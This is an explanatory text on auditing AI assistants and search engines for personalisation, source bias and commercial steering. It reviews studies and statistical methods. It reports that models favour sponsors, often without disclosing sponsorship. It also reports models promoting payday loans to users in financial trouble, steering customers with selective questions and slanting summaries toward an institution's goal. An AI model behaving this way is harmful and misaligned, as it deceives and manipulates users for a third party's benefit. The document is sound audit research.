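To find out whether an assistant treats two kinds of user differently, an auditor can create two accounts that differ in one trait, such as one for a private hospital and one for a public hospital, and ask the assistant the same questions from each. To attribute a difference in the answers to that trait, the auditor also needs to know how much the answers vary between identical accounts.

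In *Measuring Personalization of Web Search* (2017), an extended version of a 2013 paper, Hannák, Sapieżyński and colleagues used a duplicate account to separate personalisation from noise. To test whether gender affected Google's results, they created one male account, two female accounts and one with the gender "other". They treated any difference between the two female accounts as noise, and counted a difference between the male and female accounts as personalisation only if it was larger. Every account made the same 120 searches each day for 30 days.

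The researchers also removed known sources of noise. All the accounts searched at the same moment, from neighbouring internet addresses, and connected to the same data centre, because Google's data centres sometimes returned different results. They left 11 minutes between searches because one search could affect the next. When they searched from Boston for "hawaii" and then for the clothing chain "urban outfitters", the second set of results included shops in Hawaii. This carry-over disappeared after ten minutes.

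In tests with paired accounts, only login status and the location of the user's IP address measurably changed the results on either Google or Bing. Age, gender, browser and even search history made no difference beyond the noise. But paired accounts can only test traits the auditor thinks of and can fake, and real users got more personalisation than this result suggests.

### Data from real users

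Hannák and colleagues also paid 300 people two dollars each to run 80 searches through a proxy, a server that relays web traffic and in this case recorded the results. Whenever a participant searched, two newly created accounts ran the same search at the same time. The researchers could then subtract the noise:

Personalisation = P(user's result differs from a control's) − P(the two controls' results differ)

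Averaged over all positions on the page, this came to 11.7 percentage points for the 200 Google users and 15.8 for the 100 Bing users. Most of it on Google concerned location. Every search reached Google from the same internet address, yet people saw branches of shops near other places, so Google must have learned their locations another way. The artificial accounts had no such history for Google to use. The figures are probably too low, because the Google searches had to run without encryption, which switched off some kinds of personalisation.

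Donated data usually come without controls like these. The conversations that Amani and colleagues collected show what people asked and which pages came back, but not what a different selection policy would have shown them. The auditor can't hold the question fixed, because every donor asks different ones, and people who volunteer their chats may differ from those who don't. But donated data include real questions and histories that no script would contain. A browser extension could combine the two approaches by also sending each donor's question from a fresh account at the same moment.

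Asking donors to report suspicious answers is a poor substitute for measurement. For *All Eyes on the Ranker*, Rezk, Di Campli San Vito and colleagues (2026) held workshops in which 21 people inspected search results. Participants who had come to trust a convincing ranking system examined it less critically and missed manipulated results.

### Separating the system's influence from the user's taste

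If an assistant's answers to a buyer become more favourable to device A over a month, the assistant may be promoting the device, or the buyer may be asking more about its benefits. Researchers studying YouTube had the same problem, because people who watch extreme videos also get recommendations for them. Browsing records don't include the videos YouTube recommended. Ordinary bots can collect those recommendations, but they don't show what a person would have chosen without them.

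Hosseinmardi and colleagues combined bots with real people's browsing records. From the records of 87,988 Americans, they picked 125 viewing histories, 93 of which contained a lot of far-right news. For each history, four bots logged in to separate accounts and watched the same 60 videos, so YouTube had the same information about all four. One bot then watched the real person's next 60 videos. The other three followed recommendations. One always took the top video in the sidebar, and the other two picked videos at random, one from the sidebar and one from the homepage. With repetitions, this produced 1,304 runs of 120 videos.

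The difference between the first bot and the others separates the person's choices from YouTube's recommendations:

User's preference = partisanship of what the person watched − partisanship of what a recommendation-following bot watched

On average, following YouTube's suggestions led to less partisan viewing than people had chosen for themselves. This was true for all three kinds of recommendation, and the difference was larger for people who had watched more far-right videos. In a second experiment, bots switched from a far-right viewer's history to a moderate one's. Far-right videos disappeared from the sidebar after 30 to 40 videos, but a few were still on the homepage after 90.

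The first bot doesn't show what a person would have watched without recommendations, because YouTube had probably recommended some of the videos in that person's history. The bots also squeezed several months of viewing into two or three days, and the results apply only to YouTube after it changed its algorithm in 2019.

An auditor could try the same design on an assistant by replaying a real buyer's first ten questions on four accounts. One account would continue with the buyer's own questions, and the other three would accept whatever follow-up the assistant suggested. The bots on YouTube could watch the same 60 videos whatever the site recommended, but an assistant's answers become part of the conversation and vary from run to run, so the four accounts would have different histories by the second question. The buyer's later questions might not make sense after the new answers. The auditor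 would need many runs of each kind to average out this variation.

### News and election answers

Audits of assistants have mostly used simpler designs. Minici, Consonni and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing LLM Editorial Bias in News Media Exposure*, asked GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash for the ten latest articles on each of 24 topics, every evening for a week in May 2025. They compared the resulting 504 answers with Google News. Google News showed about 20 outlets per topic, compared with 11 for GPT-4o-mini, 13 for Claude and 15 for Gemini, though Gemini's difference from Google News could be due to chance.

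The outlets that GPT-4o-mini and Claude chose leaned further right than those on Google News, and Gemini's leaned slightly further left. The comparison doesn't show which of the four was balanced. The reliability results also depended on the measure used. Claude's sources were slightly less factual than Google News's according to Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that rates news outlets, but more reliable according to a list kept by Wikipedia's editors. These models are long out of date, but an auditor could easily repeat the design with new ones.

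Damião, Almeida and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence of political bias in search engines and language models before major elections*, used several reference policies at once. In the week before each of the 2024 European Parliament and US presidential elections, their bots typed neutral questions such as "who should I vote for" into four search engines. The bots used residential internet connections in five European countries and 15 places in the United States, and collected about 4,360 results pages. The researchers counted the parties and politicians in the headlines and web addresses.

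In the European results, the radical right's share of mentions on Google was 30 percentage points above its share in the polls, 32 above its previous election result and 17 above its share of media coverage. ChatGPT also mentioned the radical right more than polls or past results would predict, but not more than media coverage would. Whether ChatGPT was skewed therefore depends on whether media coverage is a fair standard.

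The study provides little evidence about what assistants retrieve. It includes only 205 answers from ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot, and ChatGPT had no access to the web. Counting mentions also doesn't distinguish an article that attacks a party from one that praises it.

NewsGuard, a company that sells reliability ratings for news sites, started its audit from suspect sources and published the results through Politico on 25 September 2026. Its analysts asked seven chatbots election questions involving 12 partisan websites that look like local newspapers, according to Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026). Of the 168 answers, 48.2% cited at least one of these sites, and only one told the reader that a site was partisan. ChatGPT had the highest rate, citing the sites in 17 of 24 answers (70.8%), and Grok the lowest, with 7 of 24 (29.2%). With so few answers per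 chatbot, smaller gaps, such as the one between ChatGPT and Copilot (13 of 24), could easily be due to chance.

The 48.2% doesn't measure how often voters come across such sites, because NewsGuard chose its questions with the sites in mind. It also doesn't show that the chatbots have a political tilt. Left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3% of the answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9%, although the test covered six of each. But NewsGuard noted that the left-leaning networks had published much more during the period. If they had published three times as many articles, a chatbot that picked articles at random would produce the same imbalance.

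A month later NPR ran its own test. Huo (2026), in *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates*, reported that ChatGPT's answers drew on such sites while Google's products avoided promoting them. ChatGPT cited the network in 19 responses, about half the total, according to Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (2026). Asked which candidates in a Michigan district cared about affordability, ChatGPT listed the Democrat Sean McCann first and linked to the Kalamazoo Beacon, whose 16 stories are all about McCann. NPR couldn't find out who runs the sites.

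In this case the influence came from whoever built the websites, and OpenAI may have had no part in it. Google's results suggest that a search system can exclude such sites, but perhaps not consistently, since 41.7% of Gemini's answers in NewsGuard's test cited a partisan lookalike.

### The consumer product and the developer interface

Many auditors send their questions through the API, the interface that lets other software use a model, instead of the product that consumers use. The API is easier to automate and gives auditors control over the model and its settings. Minici and colleagues worked this way. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) object in *LLM Spirals of Delusion* that chatbot users never encounter the API.

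Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues measured how much this matters by putting each question to the chatbot's public website and then, within a third of a second, to the API. The table gives the average overlap (Jaccard index) between the websites cited in two answers to the same question.

| Answers compared | ChatGPT | Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Two from the public website | 26.0% | 29.8% |
| Two from the API | 37.9% | 43.0% |
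| One from each | 12.0% | 14.8% |

The first two rows show how much results vary by chance, as Hannák's identical accounts did. The overlap between the public website and the API is far lower than in either row, so chance alone doesn't explain the gap. ChatGPT's API also cited manufacturers more often than its public website did, and technology magazines less often. An auditor who tested device A only through the API might report a tilt towards the manufacturer that ordinary users never see.

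The researchers couldn't determine the cause. They tried to match the models, but ChatGPT's website doesn't show logged-out visitors which model is answering, so they had to rely on the chatbot's own description of itself.

They also found that ChatGPT stated a first-person preference, such as "my pick", in 79% of the answers that recommended a product, compared with 7% for Gemini and 2% for AI Overviews. An audit that scores only the sources would miss this difference, and in the e-book experiment by Salvi and colleagues, active persuasion changed far more choices than placement did.

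### Randomness and memory

Hannák's control accounts worked well because Google's results were stable. In a pilot test, two identical browsers that searched at the same time got almost the same set of results, with a Jaccard index of 0.998. The pages ChatGPT cited in response to two identical requests, typically two or three hours apart, had an index of 0.18. With that much noise, a difference between one private-hospital account and one public-hospital account is not evidence of influence. The auditor has to ask each question many times from each account and compare the average tilt. Requests should also alternate between the accounts because, as Kirgis and colleagues point out, companies often update their models without announcing it.

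Repeated queries are harder to audit with when an assistant has memory. If an auditor asks about device A 20 times from one account, the twentieth answer may depend on the first nineteen. On Google, earlier searches affected later results for ten minutes, but an assistant with memory can draw on conversations from months ago. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues avoided this problem by using a fresh, logged-out browser for every request, but such an audit covers only the answers given to users the assistant has no history with.

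Minici and colleagues instead described the reader, telling the models that they were helping, for example, a rich, old, right-wing man. They tested all 16 combinations of wealth, age, sex and politics, and none changed the results significantly. This is weak evidence about the effect of memory, because a few words in an instruction are very different from a year of conversations. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) cite earlier research in which ChatGPT and Gemini, because of personalisation, answered identical prompts differently in real users' sessions than the bare model did.

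A better test would give several accounts the same private-hospital history and several others the same public-hospital history. The auditor could then compare the variation within each group with the difference between the groups. Two accounts per trait, which were enough for Google in 2012, would be too few.

### Searches the auditor never sees

Outside audits depend on what the company chooses to disclose. ChatGPT's API is unusually open because it reports all the pages a search returned, not only those the answer cites. In Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues' audit, it returned an average of 37 pages per request and cited three. Gemini's API lists only the sources that support the answer, so an auditor can't tell what else the search found.

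If four of the five studies in an answer favour device A, the skew may come from the query, the search engine or the assistant's choice among the results. Comparing the answer with an ordinary search engine's results can help narrow down the source. In Damião and colleagues' US test, Copilot's mix of election issues closely resembled Bing's, which Microsoft also owns, so the search engine may have contributed much of the pattern. The comparison is rough because the assistant rewords the user's question and the auditor can't always see how.

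## Controlled tests that change one thing

An auditor can rule out the query and the search engine as causes of a skewed answer by giving the assistant a fixed set of search results. The auditor can then present the same results with one feature changed. If the assistant's choices differ by more than they do between identical runs, the changed feature caused the difference.

For the hospital buyer, the auditor could give a model the same 20 studies 200 times. In half of the runs, the system prompt would name the maker of device A as a sponsor. Both halves use the same studies, so study quality couldn't explain a difference in the results, and the auditor doesn't need to measure it. However, such tests usually run through the API with a prompt the auditor wrote, and the consumer product may behave differently.

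### Changing the source

*Source Preference in the Wild* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2026) started from real searches, giving 12 models 4,822 requests for products, hotels or academic papers. Each model wrote its own queries, received up to ten results at a time and selected the ones it judged suitable. A simple count of selections would be weak evidence that the models favored a source, since a site such as Booking.com may have had better hotels for these requests or appeared higher on the list.

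To find comparable results, the researchers split each request into requirements, such as a price limit. A language model checked every result against these requirements without seeing the result's web address or the name of its source. Two results on the same list formed a pair if they came from different sources and met exactly the same requirements. The researchers then showed each list in every rotation, so a list of A, B and C also appeared as B, C, A and as C, A, B. Each item appeared in each position once, so the researchers could compare A in first place with B in first place.

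Each comparison ends in one of three ways: the model selects only the first item, only the second, or treats the two alike. Averaging these results for each source would be unfair, because a source that mostly faces unpopular rivals would look popular. The Bradley–Terry model, which also underlies many rankings of players and teams, corrects for this by giving each source a rating β. The probabilities of the three outcomes for sources 1 and 2 are then proportional to these quantities:

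- only source 1: exp(β₁)
- only source 2: exp(β₂)
- both or neither: ν × exp((β₁ + β₂)/2)

The number ν sets how common ties are. Suppose ν is 2, and a source with a rating of 0.5 faces an average source, whose rating is zero. The higher-rated source wins 32% of the comparisons, loses 19% and ties the rest. Its preference score is the difference between wins and losses, about 12 percentage points.

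For each of 12 models, Song and colleagues reported scores for the four most common sources in each of the three fields, which makes 144 combinations of model and source. In 110 of them, the model clearly preferred or avoided the source. The median score was +15 points for preferred sources and −18 for avoided ones. The models largely agreed, and all 12 preferred Walmart.

These preferences could outweigh a real difference in quality. The researchers also paired results that met the same requirements except for one, and counted the cases in which the model selected only one of the two. When it had no clear preference between the sources, it picked the worse item 19% of the time. It picked the worse item 68% of the time when that item came from a preferred source and the better one came from an avoided source. With the sources the other way round, the worse item won only 2% of the time. (All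 three figures are medians across models and fields.)

The preference may still come from differences between the items rather than from the source's name. A preferred retailer might write fuller descriptions or sell products that are better in ways the requirements did not cover. Song and colleagues therefore hid the names and web addresses in the same lists. This lowered the scores of preferred sources by 5.8 points on average and raised those of avoided sources by 5.9. These changes are modest compared with median scores of +15 and −18, so differences between the items probably explain much of the preference.

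In the cleanest test, the researchers paired an item from a preferred source with one from an avoided source, then swapped the source labels and left the titles and descriptions unchanged. They showed each version with the items in both orders. In every field, every model chose the same content more often when it had the preferred label. For products, the gain ranged from 19 percentage points for GPT-5.4-nano to 65 for Llama 4 Maverick. It was smaller for academic papers (9 to 21 points) and for hotels (3 to 24), where some of the gains could be due to chance.

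Khan and colleagues, who had earlier put different source names on equivalent items, found two ways auditors can be misled. First, when a model is asked which sources it trusts, its stated ranking often differs from the one its choices imply. GPT-4.1 Mini seemed to favour news outlets with fewer followers when asked directly, but gave more weight to high follower counts in practice. Second, the form of the label can change the result. GPT-4.1 Nano preferred Associated Press Fact Check 80% of the time under its name, but only 53% under its X handle. Auditors should therefore use labels exactly as they appear in the assistant's search results.

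Khan and colleagues also had models choose between left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning articles from a news aggregator. The models' choices depended more on the outlets than on what the articles said, and accounting for this substantially changed the conclusions about their political bias. A model that picks left-leaning articles may be responding to a few familiar newspapers rather than to their politics.

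### Measuring a strong preference

Choice rates stop being informative once a preference is very strong. In one of Song and colleagues' tests, Qwen3.5-27B chose the preferred source's item 96.4% of the time, so a preference twice as strong would look almost the same. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, avoid this problem by measuring preference in money. They show a model two equivalent products and add a sentence such as "Chosen by over 1,000 customers" to one. Then they raise that product's price until the model chooses it half the time. If the model chooses it 60% of the time when it costs 12% more and 40% of the time when it costs 18% more, the sentence is worth about 15% of the price.

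When prices were equal, six of the tested sentences and framings each won at least 95% of choices, so they seemed equally powerful. But measured in money, their effects ranged from 1.6% to 21.4% of the price. An auditor could similarly compare two sponsors' influence by raising the price of each sponsor's device until the assistant stops recommending it.

Buecheler and colleagues placed the promoted product first in half of the trials, which keeps position from favouring either product. But a model that always picks the first option will then choose each product half the time and seem to have no preference. The auditor needs to check the results for each position separately before reporting that result.

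### Preferences without a sponsor

These results don't show that anyone paid for the preference, since training alone can produce one. Song and colleagues trained three small models on pairs of products from invented retailers. When one retailer supplied the better product in 80% of the training pairs, the trained models chose that retailer's product 70% to 75% of the time when two products were equally good. The rate was about half when the retailer had supplied the better product in half the pairs. The training rewarded the models only for choosing the better product, but they learned to use the retailer's name as a shortcut.

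Missing information strengthens such shortcuts. When a request set a price limit and a listing gave no price, some models reasoned that the preferred retailer was usually cheap. Adding the same acceptable price to both listings cut the preferred retailer's share of choices by 3 to 28 percentage points across five models. Telling the models that the source had nothing to do with the price had almost no effect. So if an assistant keeps citing the manufacturer of device A, the auditor should check whether the other pages lack the figures the buyer asked for.

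### Changing the objective

An auditor can test whether an assistant favours device A for someone else's benefit by changing whom the assistant works for. *JANUS* did this in 160 scenarios from eight fields, including finance, healthcare and law. In each scenario, models summarised six facts both neutrally and for an institution with a goal. Only the system prompt changed, and the user's message kept the facts in the same shuffled order.

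The models included 99.6% of the adverse facts with the neutral prompt and 98.5% with the goal, so checking for missing facts would have revealed almost nothing. The goal affected the order and wording instead. To score the wording, Giannouris and colleagues had another model rate each mention of a fact as +1 if the wording favoured the goal, 0 if it was neutral and −1 if it worked against the goal. The average rose by 0.20, as if one mention in five had gone from neutral to favourable. For example, calling a possible cost of $8,900 "just $8,900" makes the wording more favourable without changing the number.

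The effect was strongest in scenarios about the media, the workplace and finance, and close to zero for most models in legal scenarios. An auditor who tested an assistant only on legal questions might wrongly clear it.

The two prompts differ in more than the goal. Giannouris and colleagues gave the model an institutional role only in the prompt with the goal, because a title such as "enrolment specialist" already implies a goal. The neutral prompt also told the model to use only the facts provided, an instruction they removed in a separate check. The main comparison therefore measures the combined effect of a role and a goal. This hardly matters for testing whether an operator's instructions slant a summary, though it would matter to someone trying to find which sentence in the prompt causes the slant.

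The choice of comparison is a bigger problem in *TourMart* (Liu, 2026), a test for online travel agencies that earn commission. A small language model, told to maximise commission, wrote sales messages for holiday packages. Two other models played the travellers and rated each package on qualities such as how well it seemed to fit and how risky it seemed. A fixed formula then turned the ratings into a decision. Each simulated traveller judged the same package twice, once with the sales message and once with a bare template that gave the price, the commission rate and any extras.

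With one of the traveller models, the sales message turned 12 rejections into acceptances and one acceptance into a rejection out of 143 pairs, a net gain of 7.7 percentage points. If the message made no difference, changes in either direction would be equally likely, and a split as uneven as 12 to 1 would occur only about three times in 1,000. With the other traveller model, all five changes went towards acceptance. A split that uneven would occur by chance 6% of the time, so Liu repeated that test with 270 pairs. All eight changes went towards acceptance, and a split that uneven would occur by chance less than 1% of the time.

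The result doesn't show that the commission was responsible. Any friendly paragraph might sell more holidays than a bare template, especially a template that states the agency's commission. A better comparison would be a message from the same model when instructed to serve the traveller. Liu's simulation included such instructions, but the paired test didn't use them. Liu also chose packages that travellers were close to accepting or rejecting, where a message is most likely to change the outcome, so the effect across all bookings would be smaller.

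### Changing the sponsor

The flight-booking test by Wu and colleagues has a stronger design because they chose the sponsoring airlines at random for every trial. A model that already favours a particular airline would do so whether or not that airline was a sponsor, so this bias can't explain a preference for sponsors in general. Salvi and colleagues chose the sponsored books in their shop at random, which gives the same protection.

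Choosing the sponsor at random also lets an auditor check whether an assistant's praise is biased. When a user asked to book with an airline that wasn't a sponsor, the models often brought up a sponsored flight. Because the sponsor was random, an honest assistant should describe the sponsored flight as the better one no more than half the time. When Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned a sponsored flight, it described it as better about 95% of the time. Averaged over all models, 65% of the answers that mentioned a sponsored flight didn't disclose the sponsorship.

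If two rival sponsorships are equally effective, an auditor with only two products can swap the sponsor to separate its influence from any preference the assistant already had. Suppose 75% of the studies an assistant shows favour device A when A's maker is the sponsor, and 45% do when the sponsor is the maker of its rival, device B. Each sponsorship then moves the share by 15 points, and 60% of the studies would favour A without a sponsor.

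### Changing the question

An assistant can also steer users by asking them a question. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (Li, 2026) simulates a shop in which one model asks the customer one question and another recommends a product. The recommender receives the products, the question and the answer, but no information about which product has a sponsor.

In Li's example, headphone pair A costs $103 and pair B, which is sponsored, costs $114. B scores 10 out of 10 for comfort and A scores 4. Both score 6 for battery life, and on a third feature A scores 9 and B scores 4. The assistant asks, "Which matters more, wearing comfort or battery life?" Two customers reply that comfort does, and the recommender picks B for both.

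Comfort makes up 68% of what matters to the first customer, and the third feature makes up 22%. Headphones B are the better choice for this customer, with a value of 0.80 after a small deduction for their higher price, compared with 0.53 for headphones A. For the second customer, comfort makes up 22% and the third feature 68%, so A are worth 0.76 and B only 0.53. This customer also answered truthfully, because comfort did matter more than battery life, but the assistant never asked about the feature that mattered most. The two conversations are identical, so an auditor who reads them can't tell which customer got the wrong headphones.

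Li ran 40 such cases with three kinds of question. With neutral questions, the recommender chose the sponsored product 40% of the time. When the questioner was told to ask about the sponsored product's main strength and leave out its rival's, the rate rose to 70%. Twelve of the 40 simulated customers ended up with a worse product and none with a better one. A second recommender, built on a different company's model, made the same choice in every case.

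A milder instruction changed no choices. It told the questioner that the platform would benefit from one product, but also to remain helpful. The experiment therefore shows that selective questions can steer a neutral recommender, but not that assistants ask such questions without being told to. Another limitation is that the products were invented and all followed the same simple pattern.

An auditor can find the omission by examining the assistant's questions. Li had a language model review 20 of the conversations with slanted questions. It rated all 20 recommendations as consistent with what the customer had said, but judged that none of the questions had covered the important trade-off. For example, if device A shortens operations but causes more complications than its rival, an auditor should check whether the assistant ever asks the buyer about complications.

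### What a change of objective proves

If an assistant's results start to favor one product when the auditor adds a sponsor, and favor another when the auditor changes the sponsor, that is much stronger evidence of steering than skew alone. Popularity, study quality and habits from training can all skew results, but they don't change when the auditor edits one line of the prompt. Such a test shows that the skew follows an objective other than the user's. To show that it also changes decisions, the auditor needs to test real people, and the customers in Liu's and Li's tests were simulated.

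An auditor can toggle only the objectives it knows about. Grok 4 looked up Elon Musk's opinions although nothing in its system prompt told it to, so removing the instructions one at a time would not have exposed a cause. An auditor also can't turn off a preference that comes from training. The company could train a second model without the suspect data and compare the two, but an outsider can't. If an assistant behaves the same with and without the sponsors the auditor tried, it could still favor a sponsor the auditor hasn't thought of.

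The wording of an objective can also have unexpected effects. When Wu and colleagues told models to act only in the customer's interest, many became fairer, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini recommended sponsored flights more often, in many cases more than 90% of the time. An auditor who used that instruction to create an unsponsored baseline would have had a badly slanted one.

Even varying the money at stake may reveal little of the influence. *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated Wu and colleagues' tests on 12 models. When the commission rose from 1% to 20%, the rate at which GPT-3.5 Turbo, a very old model, recommended the sponsored flight changed by no more than 7 percentage points. Raising the customer's wealth from $500 to $200,000 increased that rate by about 80 points. The model evidently responded to the request to favour sponsors and to what the customer could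 afford, but hardly at all to what the company would earn, so an auditor who varied only the commission would have missed most of the influence.

In a system with several components, one component may change an objective before the others act on it. *Same Dangerous Objective, Opposite Advice* (2026) examined a system in which one component rewrites a harmful objective. According to its own record, that component removed the deceptive tactics but kept the instruction about which outcome to favour. The paper recommends that auditors record the original objective, the rewritten one and what the whole system does when the target is reversed.

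An assistant can pass on someone else's objective even if it has none of its own. If a search engine returns one-sided results, their effect depends on how readily the model follows them. *Counterfactual Evidence Audits Predict LLM-Agent Susceptibility to Ranked Context* (Usman, 2026) tests this by keeping the question the same and swapping the documents for a mirror-image set. In one experiment, models read 50 posts about remote work and then chose a company policy. When most of the posts favoured the office, Llama 3.2-3B changed its choice from mainly remote work to a mix of remote and office work in 34 of 50 runs. Reordering a balanced set of posts had no significant effect. Gemma 4 chose the mix in all 300 runs, whatever it read.

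Usman also found that a short test with five documents on each side predicts how a model will respond to 45. Across 18 combinations of model and question, the short test flagged nine as easy to influence, all correctly, but missed four others. Passing it therefore doesn't show that a model is safe from one-sided search results.

Controlled tests are also easy to get wrong without noticing. When Maier and colleagues first rebuilt the flight test from its published description, the models seemed to recommend sponsored flights only 4.7% of the time. The figure was too low because the model grading the answers had run out of space before giving its verdicts, and the software had recorded these cases as unclear. After this was fixed, the rate for the same answers was still 47%, 65% or 71%, depending on which of three models graded them.

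### Asking for a comparison table

Maier and colleagues also tested what users can do for themselves. They added one of four short requests to the customer's message but did not change the system prompt or its sponsors. The table shows how often the models then recommended the sponsored flight.

| Request added by the user | Ten open models | GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 53.0% |
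| Act as my independent travel adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Disregard any instruction to favour sponsored airlines | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| List every flight in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0% |

Asking for a table and telling the model to pick the cheapest acceptable flight almost eliminated sponsored recommendations. The instruction to pick the cheapest flight worked nearly as well without a table, and nobody tested a table on its own. The clear criterion therefore probably accounted for most of the reduction, which is less help to a hospital buyer who has to weigh cost against safety. A table of studies would also contain only what the search had found.

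The exception is harmful products. In another test, a user in financial trouble asked for advice, and the system prompt told the assistant to promote payday lenders, which offer short-term loans at very high interest. The ten open models promoted such loans in 958 of 1,000 answers, and the two OpenAI models in all 200. Maier and colleagues didn't try the table here. They argue that it wouldn't help, because someone in financial distress can't shop around, and that only safety training would make the assistant refuse.

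## Audits that use the search records

A controlled test shows how an assistant behaves in cases the auditor set up. To find out what it did for real hospital buyers, the auditor needs the records of their searches. These records cover only the documents the assistant opened, but if they also record how likely it was to choose each one, the auditor can estimate what the rest of the candidate pool looked like.

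### Weighting by selection probability

Research on recommender systems has long faced this problem, because people mostly rate films they expected to like. *Recommendations as Treatments* (Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2016) corrected for it by dividing each observed rating by its selection probability, the chance that it would be observed. A rating with a one-in-ten chance of being observed then counts as ten ratings, because about nine others like it are missing.

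The same correction works for the evenly split pool of 20 studies. A random draw would give each study a 5% chance of being the first one the assistant opens. This assistant gives each favourable study a 7.5% chance and each unfavourable one 2.5%. Each study's weight is 5% divided by its actual chance.

| Studies | Number in pool | Chance of selecting each | Times opened in 100 searches | Weight | Weighted count |
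|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable | 10 | 7.5% | 75 | 0.67 | 50 |
| Unfavourable | 10 | 2.5% | 25 | 2 | 50 |

The auditor can tell from the weighted counts that the pool is evenly split, without reading the unopened studies. The opened studies were 75% favourable, so the tilt relative to a random draw is 25 percentage points.

Schnabel and colleagues tested the method on film ratings for which they knew every true value. They revealed about 5% of the ratings, mostly high ones, and used them to score two sets of predictions. One set wrongly gave five stars to many films that people had rated one star, and the other did the same with films rated four stars. The first set looked far better on the revealed ratings alone, with an average error of 0.011 against 0.173. But its true error was 0.102, about four times the other set's 0.026. The revealed ratings missed most of its mistakes because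 people seldom rate films they hate. Weighting the revealed ratings recovered both true errors almost exactly.

The weighting makes the estimate noisier. If each search has a 9.5% chance of opening any given favourable study and a 0.5% chance of opening any given unfavourable one, then 100 searches open about five unfavourable studies, each with a weight of 10. If they happen to open eight instead, the estimated unfavourable share of the pool rises from 50% to 62%. These 100 searches provide about as much information as 19 random draws.

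The probabilities also have to be right. *Bias and Debias in Recommender System* (2020), a survey of the field, describes checking them as an open problem except in simple cases such as position bias.

### Interleaving two rankings

An operator can compare two selection policies on live users without estimating any probabilities. In the standard experiment, the operator shows one ranking to half the users and the other to the rest. Interleaving merges the two rankings into a single list for everyone and counts how often users choose items from each.

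*Harnessing the Power of Interleaving and Counterfactual Evaluation for Airbnb Search Ranking* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes Airbnb's version. A coin flip decides which of two rankings goes first. At each step, the software takes the next unused item from each ranking. If the items differ, it adds both to the merged list in the order set by the coin and records which ranking supplied each. If they are the same, it adds the item once and credits neither ranking. For example, if C goes first, rankings C (a, b, c, d, e) and T (b, c, a, f, g) merge into a, b, c, d, f. A booking of a or d counts for C, and a booking of b or f counts for T. Each ranking is equally likely to get the higher place in every pair, so position bias favours neither.

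With interleaving, Airbnb needed about a fiftieth of the traffic that separate groups would have required for the same statistical power. Interleaving needs less traffic because each user chooses between results from both rankings. Suppose 95% of buyers order a device when the list leads with an excellent one, and 90% do when it leads with an adequate one, because most people settle for what they see. Detecting that gap with separate groups takes about 870 buyers. If buyers see both devices in one list and 80% pick the excellent one, 20 buyers are enough. *Theoretical Analysis on the Efficiency of Interleaved Comparisons* (2023) also concludes, more generally, that interleaving is more efficient when a user's decision to leave the list depends on how relevant an item is.

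With the operator's help, an auditor could merge the links an assistant picks with a sponsor and those it picks without one into a single list, then count which links buyers open. This method, called interleaving, would show which links people prefer, but a sponsor's pages may be attractive and still misleading. Interleaving also requires a list of links, so it wouldn't work for an assistant that writes one answer from all its documents.

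### Searches that react to what they find

Deep research agents search repeatedly and then write a report with citations. They are harder to correct than a film recommender because each document an agent reads can change its next query and its decision to stop. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) adapted the weighting to these agents in *Search Shapes Conclusions*.

The method again scores documents from −1 to 1, and estimates the average score of all N documents in a pool that the auditor fixes in advance. This average may not match the truth about the question, since the pool itself may be skewed.

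Before the search, a statistical model predicts every document's score. The search then reveals the real scores of the documents that the agent opens, and the auditor uses the prediction errors on those documents to correct the average prediction:

Estimate = m̄ + (1/K) × Σ (Yₜ − mₜ) / (N × pₜ × sₜ)

Here m̄ is the average prediction for the whole pool and K is the maximum number of rounds. Yₜ and mₜ are the actual and predicted scores of the document opened in round t. The two weights come from pₜ, the chance of selecting that document, and sₜ, the chance that the search reaches round t. If an agent usually stops after good news, there are few records of what it would have read next, so the searches that continue past good news must count for more.

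In the same pool of 20 studies, the true average is 0, the average prediction is 0.1 and the limit is two rounds. In the first round, the assistant opens a favourable study with a predicted score of 0.4 and a selection probability of 7.5%. The error of 0.6, divided by 20 × 0.075 × 1, adds 0.4. This assistant continues only half the time after a favourable study. Here it continues and opens an unfavourable study with a predicted score of −0.2 and a selection probability of 2.5%. The error of −0.8, divided by 20 × 0.025 × 0.5, adds −3.2. The estimate is 0.1 + (0.4 − 3.2)/2, or −1.3, which is impossible on a scale that ends at −1. The plain average of the two opened studies is 0, which happens to equal the true average.

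Over all the paths that the search could take, such errors cancel. Xiao and colleagues prove that the estimate is correct on average under these conditions:

- The model makes its predictions before the search begins.
- The recorded probabilities are the ones the system really used.
- Every document has some chance of selection at every point in the search.
- Every round has some chance of taking place.

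The predictions can be poor. That makes the estimate noisier but doesn't bias it.

An auditor with one short search can't rely on the errors to cancel out. Xiao and colleagues therefore keep only part of the correction, a step called shrinkage, and limit the result to the range from −1 to 1. Keeping half of the correction in the example would give −0.6. These changes make the result less erratic, but the proof no longer applies to it.

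### Documents the search can never reach

Weighting cannot correct for documents that had no chance of selection, so when a pool contains such documents, Xiao and colleagues report a range of possible values for the pool average. If these documents make up a share ρ of the pool, the range has width 2ρ, because they could all score −1 or all score 1.

Suppose the assistant can never select four of the 20 studies, so ρ is 0.2, and the other 16 include ten favourable studies and six unfavourable ones. The average of those 16 is 0.25. The average of the whole pool must then lie between 0 and 0.4, so between 50% and 70% of the studies are favourable. Further searching by the same assistant cannot narrow this range.

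The range becomes almost useless when an assistant always picks the top result. In a simulation by Xiao and colleagues with no randomness in the choice of documents, only 3.6% of the pool could be reached on average. The ranges contained the true value in all 16,000 cases, but with so little of the pool reachable, a range covers about 96% of the scale.

### How well the correction worked

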